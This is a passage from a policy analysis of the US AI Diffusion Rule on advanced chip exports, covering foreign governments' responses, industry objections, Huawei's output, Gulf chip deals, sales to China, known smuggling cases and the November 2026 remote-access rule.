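In April, the Swiss economics ministry's trade secretariat confirmed that it had hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, to help get full access to AI chips. Swiss newspapers said the contract also covered any lobbying against a new 31% American tariff on Swiss goods, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the spending was a response to Switzerland's rank.

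### Israel and the export law

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule hoped it would encourage other governments to adopt American security standards. Israel's response is the best evidence that it might have done so. The day after BIS released the rule, Israel's economy ministry said it was trying to improve the country's standing under American regulations by developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards". Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reported the statement and explained why Israel might not yet have met those standards.

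A few years earlier, the United States and Israel had begun talks called Trusted Technologies. The United States would form a strategic technology forum with Israel, and Israel would consider ways to prevent technology leaks. The talks stalled after the Israeli government fell, and the next government did not make them a high priority. Orit Farkash-Hacohen, one of the ministers who had started the talks, chaired the parliamentary subcommittee on AI by 2025. At the hearing on 15 January, she stressed that Israel was now in the same category as Yemen.

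Ariel Sobelman, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told the subcommittee that Israel had to finish the talks if it wanted the United States to recognize it as a Tier 1 country. He also thought Israel's declining position in AI had made it less valuable to Washington. He warned against relying on the next administration to cancel the restrictions.

In February, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the issue with the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said afterward that the Americans planned to remove Israel from the restricted list. But Globes reported that its sources expected the United States to demand rules against technology leaks in return, and that Israel's finance ministry was already holding talks about the necessary arrangements.

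According to Ynetnews' *Left out of the future*, Elad Dvir, who headed the defense establishment's AI branch, told the subcommittee that the establishment was buying chips faster to get them before the limits applied. BIS had worried about this kind of stockpiling with earlier controls. In the same month, another part of the Israeli government was talking about meeting American standards.

In March 2026, Israel's economy ministry published a draft law on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It would replace orders from 2004 and 2006, give officials more power to inspect and fine companies, and cover some goods that only pass through Israel. The ministry expected license applications to at least double and asked for 25 more staff. Shibolet's *Israel's Proposed New Dual-Use Export Control Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, also reports that the ministry's export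 control agency thought most dual-use exports might be leaving the country without the required licenses.

If the agency was right, BIS had a good reason to put Israel in Tier 2. Nothing similar has become public about Poland or Switzerland, so giving all three the same rank is harder to defend.

Whether the ranking led to the draft law is much less clear. Shibolet lists access to critical technologies among the reasons for strong export controls, which fits the Diffusion Rule well. But Shibolet doesn't mention the rule, and neither does *Publication of Draft Bill* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Herzog Fox & Neeman. That summary gives broader reasons for the draft, such as Israel's lack of a full law on these exports and the growing use of civilian technology with potential risks.

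The timing doesn't show whether the ranking led to the draft either. The United States had been asking for better protection since 2021, and BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule ten months before the draft appeared. The ranking may have prompted Israel to start work that continued after enforcement stopped, or Israel may have reformed an outdated system for its own reasons. The draft would not necessarily cover AI chips, since its control list comes from international arrangements, though Israel could add items of its own.

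### Whether the ranking gave Washington leverage

No other government is known to have changed its export controls because of the Diffusion Rule. India treated its rank as negotiable. An Indian official told the Economic Times that the limits were "not an immediate crisis" and that India would raise them through its existing technology partnership with the United States (Outlook Business, *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission*). A month later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi met President Trump at the White House, and they issued a statement on cooperation in defense, technology and other areas, which *100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) discusses.

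The reactions of smaller countries are less well documented. Chavez and Eitel described the Baltic states as "deeply concerned", but they were not quoting a government. PISM says several countries that had joined the EU since 2004 criticized the division, but does not name them.

| Government | Diplomatic response | Change to export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Raised it with the US ambassador, Vice President Vance and Secretary of State Rubio | None known |
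| Switzerland | Held talks and hired Akin Gump | None known |
| Israel | Netanyahu raised it with Lutnick | Draft law in March 2026, with no proven link |
| India | Planned to use its technology partnership | None known |

By the time BIS dropped enforcement, no country had been listed as giving the government assurances needed for a larger allocation. The offer might have failed even if the rule had survived. Poland, for example, expected to use only a small part of its allocation, so it had little reason to promise anything in return for a larger one. It wanted to be in Tier 1, but BIS had not said what a country had to do to get there. Extra chips would have appealed more to a country with large data center projects, such as India, though another 50,000 H100s might not have been enough to change its policies.

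Supporters of the ranking can fairly reply that four months was too short a test. No government could have been expected to negotiate with Washington, write a new export law and pass it between January and May. Israel took about five years to produce a draft after the first American request. The administration that designed the rule was in office for only the rule's first week, and its successor was taking comments until 15 May, so it made sense for governments to lobby first and put off expensive reforms until they knew whether the tiers would last. In March, Standerski saw "a big chance" that Poland would reach Tier 1, based on talks with the new administration rather than any planned change to Polish controls.

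The short time available explains why so few governments acted, but even with more time, Poland and Switzerland would not have known what to fix. Israel had some idea of what the United States wanted, because American officials had been asking for it for years. The choice was even clearer for the Emirati company G42, which gave up its Chinese investments and equipment in return for American chips. In both cases, the United States had made specific requests. A low rank might have added pressure to such requests, but there is little sign that it could have worked without them.

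The tiers could also have given Washington leverage over matters unrelated to chips. Eitel told Davies that the Trump administration might refuse to raise a European country's limit until that country met NATO's spending targets or supported peacekeeping in Ukraine. This might have worked, but a country's tier would then have depended partly on its defense budget, and companies would have learned less from the tier about the risk of diversion.

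When BIS dropped enforcement in May, Gawkowski pointed out that Polish officials had spent months arguing for the change, according to Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025). Sikorski was glad that Rubio had listened to Poland. Poland's arguments may have helped, but BIS lifted the limits for every Tier 2 country, including those that had neither complained nor improved their controls.

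## The case for wider sales and separate deals with governments

Companies that sell American chips and computing power objected to the Diffusion Rule as strongly as Tier 2 governments did. They argued that rationing chips would push customers to Chinese suppliers, and that the United States would lose both sales and influence. The Trump administration accepted much of this argument when it dropped the rule. It then began negotiating access to chips through separate deals with foreign governments.

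### Who wanted the rule scrapped and who wanted it changed

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had the most obvious commercial interest in wider sales. In a January 2025 statement, its vice president Ned Finkle called the rule "misguided" and said it would do nothing to improve American security. Finkle also complained that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. This objection was weak because the rule exempted gaming chips outside Tier 3.

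Oracle rents out computing power from data centers around the world, so limits on Tier 2 countries threatened its business abroad. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) attacked the rule about a week before its release, apparently working from a draft. He accepted controls on chips used to design weapons or train the most advanced models, and wanted BIS to target those uses and leave ordinary cloud services alone.

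Glueck also claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. That figure is hard to believe, because Tier 1 had most of the world's AI data center capacity and sales there would have stayed almost unrestricted. Even losing every sale in Tier 2 would not have shrunk the market by 80% unless nearly all future growth was going to happen there.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, asked for "a significant rethink". In its *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), it had already complained that BIS made such a large change without meaningful advice from the industry. The association wanted BIS to use its older partner groups, A:5 and A:6, to decide which countries were low-risk. That would have ranked Poland, India, Switzerland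 and Singapore higher, but not Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which were in neither group at the time.

The association also thought buyers would misuse the country allocations. They might apply early and ask for more chips than they needed to shut out competitors, and one big cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation. The purchase-order requirement partly dealt with this. The biggest cloud companies could have avoided the allocation through universal status, but a smaller American cloud company without that status had more reason to worry.

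A day after the Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, BIS published a rule that presumed most unfinished advanced chips were meant for data centers. The Semiconductor Industry Association feared that BIS would count the same chip against a quota each time it moved between factories. A country with many packaging plants could then have reached its limit without gaining any computing power. The manufacturing exception should have covered most of these movements, but the association pointed out that the exception left out repair and refurbishment.

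Some criticism of the rule came from outside the chip industry. In *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, John Villasenor recommended shelving the rule and starting again. He expected the percentage limits to push approved American companies toward three large Tier 2 countries, leaving little for smaller ones. He also predicted that the approved companies would grow close to their regulators and use the relationship to keep out new competitors. But Villasenor did not discuss the country allocation or the small-order exception, which would have given smaller countries other ways to buy chips.

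Some chip analysts also saw the rule as favoring particular companies. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) includes the phrases "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in its full title.

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft nevertheless asked the new administration to remove the numerical limits and stop putting allies and partners in Tier 2. It wanted the administration to keep the security conditions for data centers and give the Commerce Department enough resources to enforce them. Poland, Switzerland, India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia were among the countries it considered wrongly placed.

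Microsoft openly stated its interest. It had data centers in the listed countries and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. It also had a less obvious interest in the security conditions, because a company of its size could meet them more easily than a small competitor.

### How quotas might help Chinese suppliers

A company that builds its products on a cloud service needs to know it can get more computing power in later years. Microsoft said its customers in Tier 2 already doubted this. If they couldn't rely on American supply, they would look elsewhere, most obviously to China. Microsoft compared the danger with China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier.

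Oracle made the same comparison more fully when it opposed a later bill on remote access to chips. Glueck (2026), in *How we win*, argued that Huawei won telecom markets with low prices and state-backed loans, and that its customers then found its equipment too expensive to replace. On this view, Chinese AI technology only has to be good enough and arrive first. Glueck cited David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who said America would be winning if its technology made up 80% of the world's computing power in five years.

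Villasenor also argued that lost foreign sales would eventually weaken American chip companies at home too, because they use that income to develop the next generation of chips. This argument holds only if the companies have chips left to sell. When chips are scarce, a chip that BIS keeps out of Malaysia goes to a buyer in Texas, and Nvidia earns about the same.

CSIS described a way for China to gain influence without selling chips. Because the Diffusion Rule exempted published model weights, Tier 2 countries would have had a reason to rely more on open models, to which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were leading contributors. This risk seems more serious than the loss of chip sales in the short term, because anyone can copy a published model.

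### How many countries would have reached their quota

The argument about chips depends on how many more chips Tier 2 countries wanted than BIS would have allowed, and on how many chips Chinese companies could have supplied.

Only a few Tier 2 countries clearly wanted more than the rule allocated them. Poland and probably Switzerland were allocated more than they needed, but Malaysia's allocation was far too small for its planned data centers.

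The UAE and Saudi Arabia would have gone furthest over their limits. By July 2025, they had struck deals for "well over a million" Nvidia and AMD chips over several years, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). Even if none were faster than an H100, a million chips would equal 20 country allocations, and the two countries had one each. Approved companies could have installed some of the chips outside the allocations, but the gap would still have been large.

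Villasenor counted about 150 countries in the middle tier. Together with China and the rest of Tier 3, they had less than a quarter of the world's AI data center capacity, so most of them probably had too few large projects to reach their quotas before 2028. The quotas would have mattered a great deal to only a small group of countries.

### How many chips Huawei could sell

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who had ordered BIS not to enforce the Diffusion Rule a month earlier, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year (*Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025*, 2025). He expected "most or all" of them to go to Chinese companies. He also warned against complacency, because China was investing heavily in production.

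The 200,000 figure was probably too low. The Wall Street Journal reported planned deliveries of more than 800,000, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000. But each Huawei chip is much weaker than Nvidia's current ones, so Huawei's share of computing power is far smaller than its share of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion using assumptions chosen to favor Huawei, as did the Institute for Progress, a think tank. David Feith cited the institute's estimate in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) to argue for tighter controls on China.

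| Estimate | Year | Huawei's output | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Most or all for buyers in China |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2025 | 800,000 chips | 5% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips | Less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
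| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1% to 2% of US production |

The estimates of chip numbers differ widely, but those that measure computing power all give Huawei 5% or less of the American total.

SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about one part of Chinese production, forecasting that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, would soon have enough capacity for millions of them. That wouldn't remove the shortage, because AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI found that memory was limiting Huawei's production in 2026, and that much of its earlier production had relied on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts. If Huawei had to use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

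Huawei was also short of chips for its customers at home. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei couldn't meet demand and had raised the price of one of its main chips by 60%. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of those chips in Inner Mongolia. In 2025, Huawei approached possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering quantities in the low thousands, according to Advisor Perspectives.

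Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total output for 2026 at about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Exporting a tenth of that would have filled fewer than two country allocations.

The argument about Chinese suppliers therefore fails for the years the quotas covered. The quotas would have restricted countries that wanted hundreds of thousands of chips, and Huawei had far fewer to spare. It could have supplied a country that wanted 5,000, but that country could have bought as many American chips under its allocation.

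The Semiconductor Industry Association itself asked BIS to find out whether foreign chips of comparable quality were available in large enough quantities to make the controls ineffective. This was a sensible test, and Huawei's chips would have failed it on both quality and quantity.

The industry's case is stronger over the longer term. BIS might have kept the quotas into the 2030s, when Huawei could have many more chips to sell, and customers choose suppliers years in advance. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but a government that only wants to run a chatbot for its civil servants might accept chips that far behind.

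### Huawei's foreign sales without quotas

BIS never enforced the quotas, so Huawei's progress abroad since 2025 gives some idea of what happens without them. In May 2025, a Malaysian minister said the country would be the first outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend chips. The government soon played down the claim, and Huawei said it had sold none there, as Fortune (2025) reported.

By September 2026, Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's chips for a national AI project worth about $494 million, although it had signed nothing. No foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before, according to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Huawei was also reportedly preparing to launch its chips in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*).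 South Korea had been in Tier 1, so its companies could have bought as many American chips as they wanted even under the Diffusion Rule.

These cases weaken the claim that quotas were the reason customers would turn to Huawei. A government may want a second supplier because it is cheaper, because Nvidia's chips are hard to get, or because it doesn't trust any one country. But Malaysia's interest gives some support to the industry's argument. The United States had changed its chip policy several times since 2023, and a cautious Malaysian official could reasonably worry that it would change again.

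Huawei also began renting out computing power from its newest chips to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, two months after it did so in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting lets Huawei share a limited number of chips among many foreign customers, so it may win influence with fewer chips than it would need for direct sales. It is too early to tell whether many customers want the service.

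### Why the administration dropped the rule

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule. It argued mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading" them to second-tier status. The administration was adopting earlier complaints from companies about the rule's cost and from allied governments about their rank.

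"Downgrading" fits Poland's experience well but Saudi Arabia's less well. Saudi buyers already needed licenses, and the small-order exception would have made modest purchases easier for them.

BIS issued guidance with the announcement, warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. O'Melveny told its clients that BIS also listed signs of diversion that exporters should look for.

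The warning about Huawei partly conflicts with the case for wider sales. If customers preferred American chips whenever they could buy them, Washington would have had less need to threaten those who chose Chinese ones. The administration seems to have wanted both to attract buyers and to penalize those who refused. No government had openly defied the warning by September 2026, according to Stan, though Malaysia was considering the chip that BIS had named.

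BIS also promised a replacement rule. O'Melveny expected it to rely on negotiations with individual countries, with limits that reflected trade and foreign policy as well as security. Each government might then have to seek its own terms, whereas the Diffusion Rule had set the same terms for about 150 countries at once.

The year of doubt about the headquarters test did harm. Feith, who thought there were some good reasons to drop the rule, told the Senate that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had apparently been able to buy Nvidia's latest chips for months.

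### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

President Trump was touring the Gulf the week BIS dropped the rule. The UAE and the United States announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE had promised to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to bring its security rules closer to US rules.

Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to the Emirati company G42, and American companies would use the rest. Even if each chip were rated no higher than an H100, 500,000 chips would be ten times the UAE's three-year allocation under the Diffusion Rule.

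The first large approvals did not come until November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. Each approval covered more than two and a half times a country allocation, though the companies may have received far fewer chips. The department said both companies had to meet "rigorous" security and reporting requirements, but it did not describe them in detail.

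The UAE gained much more in July 2026. The Commerce Department moved it to the most favored partner group, A:5, making it the first Arab country in the group, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The Emirati government and approved companies could now get advanced chips without a license. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42 among those companies, along with American firms operating in the country, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

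The department cited reasons beyond chips, including decades of joint work against Iran. It said the UAE had "played a key role" in the American and Israeli campaign that began in February 2026, was America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, and had more than $1 trillion invested in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the new access as a reward.

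These reasons bear on one of BIS's old criteria, since helping in a war is strong evidence of shared security interests. They have little to do with the other, because a brave ally and generous investor can still have data center operators who rent chips to the wrong customers. G42's break with Huawei was better evidence on that criterion.

The Gulf states have also come to depend heavily on the American company Nvidia. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, called this a huge bet and wrote that turmoil at the company in November 2026 could complicate their plans. Their choice of Nvidia supports the industry's belief that rich customers prefer American chips when they can get them.

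### The exports program and an abandoned draft

In July 2025, President Trump also signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program to promote American technology in other countries. Groups of companies would propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular foreign markets. The Commerce Department would choose the most promising for government support, including help with financing.

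Like the Diffusion Rule, the program aimed to spread American technology and standards. But the rule offered extra chips to governments that accepted conditions, while the program offered exporters help with sales. The packages still had to comply with export controls, so the program did not determine how many chips each country could have.

In March 2026, press reports described a draft rule whose requirements depended on the size of the order, even for allies. Buyers of more than 1,000 chips would have needed approval in advance. For the largest purchases, the buyer's government would have had to reach an agreement with Washington and invest in American AI infrastructure. BIS withdrew its draft from White House review that month.

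Grading orders by size would have solved some problems with the Diffusion Rule. Poland and Spain would have faced the same terms, and a small buyer in either country could have ignored most of the system. But many allied companies that had never needed a license would have needed one, so grading by size might have caused as much anger as the tiers did.

The investment condition is harder to defend on security grounds, because a new data center in Ohio doesn't make chips in Riyadh any safer. The condition might keep more computing power in the United States, which was one of the aims behind the Diffusion Rule, but it would also favor governments with money. Kenya probably couldn't meet it, even if it guarded its chips better than the UAE, which could meet it easily.

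### Selling to China itself

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some advanced chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. China had been the target of the bureau's chip controls from the start. The change covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. These include Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as the H100 and more memory, but not the newer B200.

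An exporter had to meet several conditions:

- The sales could not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- Total shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number of the same product shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment before it left the country.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

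President Trump had also said in December 2025 that the US government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales.

If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, exporters could apply to send China up to 200,000. That is four times what the Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import over three years under its allocation. BIS could still refuse any application, but its policy had changed greatly in a year.

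The rule also treated Chinese companies oddly. One that wanted H200s for a data center in Shenzhen could get a case-by-case review, but BIS would presume denial if the data center was in Malaysia.

Few chips seem to have shipped under the rule at first. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that China had received no H200s as of April. He thought the Chinese government might be holding back purchases so that its AI companies would have to rely on Huawei.

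The effect on Huawei is uncertain. If Huawei lost sales in China to American chips, it would have less money to develop better ones, which may be why Beijing was reluctant. But Huawei exported so little mainly because Chinese customers wanted everything it could make. Large American sales to China would meet some of that demand and could free Huawei to export chips to Malaysia or Egypt. Feith similarly argued that selling China more American chips would help its companies build stronger cloud services and export them. People who want to keep Huawei out of foreign markets therefore have good reason to be cautious about selling to China, even if they support wider sales elsewhere.

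The condition about American orders is also relevant to Villasenor's argument about lost income. BIS probably would not have required exporters to prove that there were enough chips for American customers if Nvidia had plenty left over.

### Bargaining compared with published tiers

An advantage of bargaining is that Washington can request something specific, as when it asked G42 to give up Huawei's equipment, and the other side knows what it will get in return.

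Negotiators can also fit a deal to a country's needs, agreeing on more chips where there is demand and insisting on stricter inspections in return.

Speed depends on how many governments need a deal. The Commerce Department took six months to approve the first large sales to G42 and Humain, and another eight to let approved Emirati companies buy without licenses. Both companies' governments were rich and had the President's personal attention. If BIS had to negotiate with more than 100 others, many would wait for years. Under the Diffusion Rule, small buyers could have ordered at once, and BIS promised to decide on a complete application for universal status within 30 days. After May 2025, countries such as Poland, India and Brazil avoided the wait only because BIS asked nothing of them.

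The tiers were also more transparent, at least about limits, because any company could read how many chips its country could import through 2027. With separate deals, a Malaysian company can't easily tell what its government would have to offer to match the UAE's terms, because those terms grew out of a war, a trading relationship and large investments. Companies dislike this uncertainty. In July 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained to Fortune (2026) about American limits on access to certain AI models, saying, "Without rules, businesses can't plan." His point applies to chips as well.

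Neither the Diffusion Rule nor separate deals treat countries equally. The rule put Spain above Portugal without stating a reason. Separate deals put the UAE above Saudi Arabia in July 2026, although both had made large chip agreements a year earlier. Unlike the rule, a deal gives a government a way to improve its position, but wealthy and militarily useful governments have far more to offer.

Bargaining also creates a greater risk of favoritism, although governments could have lobbied for a better tier too. The July 2026 rule included a promise that BIS would "favorably review" applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce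 Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule.

There is no proof that the investment influenced the rule. MGX is a major investor in AI, so BIS could have had ordinary reasons to mention it. But BIS singled out one firm and published no standard, so outsiders can't check whether an equally secure firm without that connection would have received the same promise.

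## Whether a country's tier predicts diversion to China

The Diffusion Rule's tiers and the later deals with Gulf governments both made a buyer's access to chips depend largely on its country. Some of the rule's critics thought trust should depend instead on things an inspector can check, such as who owns a company, how well it guards a data center, or where a particular chip is. Microsoft took roughly this view when it asked the administration to keep the security conditions for data centers and remove the numerical limits.

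American officials sometimes talk this way too. On 1 December 2026, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, told reporters that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). He also praised Singapore's cooperation, two weeks after the US government named it one of five countries with a high risk of diversion.

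A country's tier could still be useful if it predicted where chips would be diverted to China. BIS published no evidence that its tiers did, but publicly known smuggling cases allow a rough test.

### Smuggling cases by tier

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now accepts that smugglers are geting the company's chips into China. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling.

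Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes his defense as a claim that the company didn't know. These admissions confirm that smuggling happens, but they don't show how many chips are involved or which countries they pass through.

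The best-known estimate of how many AI chips are smuggled into China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Customs statistics don't record smuggled goods, so they relied on public reports of smuggling and assumptions about unreported cases, and the top of their range is more than 20 times the bottom.

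If the median is right, smugglers moved nearly three times as many chips in one year as the rule would have let a typical Tier 2 country import in three years. But the estimate is a total for chips reaching China, so it can't show whether diversion was more common in Tier 2 countries than in Tier 1 countries.

Individual cases are more useful for judging whether a country's tier predicts diversion. The table sorts six of them by the places the chips or servers passed through on the way to China. The American cases come from Justice Department announcements, and most are still allegations.

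| Case | Places before China | Tier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | US, Singapore, Malaysia | 1 and 2 | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Florida exporters | US, Malaysia, Thailand | 1 and 2 | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | US | 1 | Guilty pleas, made public in December 2025 |
| Super Micro servers | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia | 1 and 2 | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
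| Server sales in Singapore | Singapore, Malaysia | 2 | Fraud charges in Singapore against three people, February 2025 |
| Megaspeed | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia | 2 | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |

Hao Global exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In the case involving Super Micro, an American server maker, prosecutors say a buyer in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers, though they don't claim that all of them reached China. They did not charge Super Micro.

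The allegations against Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, are larger still. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region. Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

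The cases appear to support the ranking. Of the 18 partners, only Taiwan is in the table, and every other foreign stop was in Tier 2. In January 2025, the tiers would have helped an official guess whether the next big case would run through Malaysia or Norway.

But the same official would have learned very little about Poland from its tier. Only four of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries are identified in the table, all of them in Southeast Asia, and most of the tier has no known case. BIS could have predicted the Southeast Asian cases just as well by listing those four countries.

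The United States and Malaysia each appear in four of the six cases, more than any other country. Ranking foreign countries would not have helped in the Texas case, because the known offense happened in the United States.

### Why the cases are a poor sample

Known smuggling cases depend on where police and prosecutors look. The Justice Department can most easily charge people who live and keep their records in the United States, which probably exaggerates the American share of known cases. Officials have also been watching Singapore and Malaysia closely for several years. A country with no known cases may have no smuggling, or its customs service may not have inspected the shipments.

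The number of chips diverted also depends on how many a country imports. Suppose one country imports 200,000 chips, another imports 2,000, and smugglers divert 1% of each. The first loses 2,000 chips and the loss is reported in the news, while the second loses 20 and nobody notices. The risk per chip is the same in both countries, but there are good reasons to send more inspectors to the first.

A fair test of the tiers would divide the number of chips diverted from each country by the number it imported. Nobody outside government has the first number, and even the second is hard to measure. Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2025 attributed 18% of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but the company said it shipped less than 2% of its sales there. Singapore looks like one of the world's largest chip markets by billing but a modest one by shipments, because many companies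 are billed through offices there.

The evidence therefore weakly supports the idea that chips sent to Southeast Asia were riskier than chips sent to the 18 partners, but it doesn't support putting Portugal in the same tier as Malaysia.

### Whether the quotas would have worked anyway

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule can defend it better by pointing to its quotas than by claiming that tiers predict diversion. A quota limits how many chips can leak from a country even if officials trust the wrong buyer. Megaspeed's $7.5 billion, for example, would buy 300,000 H100s at the $25,000 each implied by CSIS's figures, which is six times one country's allocation. The real number was probably lower, because the money also paid for servers and for newer, more expensive chips.

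To exceed the quotas, Megaspeed would have needed national approved status, which would have required it to disclose its customers and its ties to China. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reports documents showing $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, which suggests the company planned to do much more. The Diffusion Rule would very likely have slowed Megaspeed, although any chips it received before 2025 would not have counted toward the quotas.

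This counts in the rule's favor, but requiring licenses for large orders from every country would have given BIS the same chance to question Megaspeed without also limiting exports to Switzerland.

### Renting chips in a trusted country

Some of Washington's concerns about Megaspeed don't involve smuggling. The company built data centers across Southeast Asia, and until November 2026 data centers like these could legally supply computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). Investigators suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China, but a Chinese company that only wants to train a model can use the chips where they are.

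Chinese companies can also rent chips in Tier 1 countries, such as Japan. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection, at a site near Osaka that had about 15,000 of them. If they were B200s, which have a TPP of 36,000 each, their total was 540 million TPP. That is more than two thirds of the three-year allocation the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland, a Tier 2 country.

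Japan was in Tier 1, and nothing in this arrangement suggests that Japanese export enforcement failed. The chips went to a Japanese company and stayed in Japan, while Tencent used them over the internet. A ranking based on how well governments stop goods from leaving can't account for remote use. It might even make the problem worse, because a Tier 1 company could buy unlimited chips and so would have more to rent out.

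The Diffusion Rule dealt with remote use mainly through promises by Tier 1 buyers and approved companies not to help outsiders train models with more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company that rented 5,000 H100s in Osaka to run a chatbot or train smaller models would apparently have been within the rules. This was a serious gap, because companies have since trained many leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

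### The November 2026 control on remote access

A November 2026 BIS rule takes a different approach to remote use. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country or have an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

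This limit is much lower. At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit covers running models as well as training them. BIS exempted only commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considered them less of a threat.

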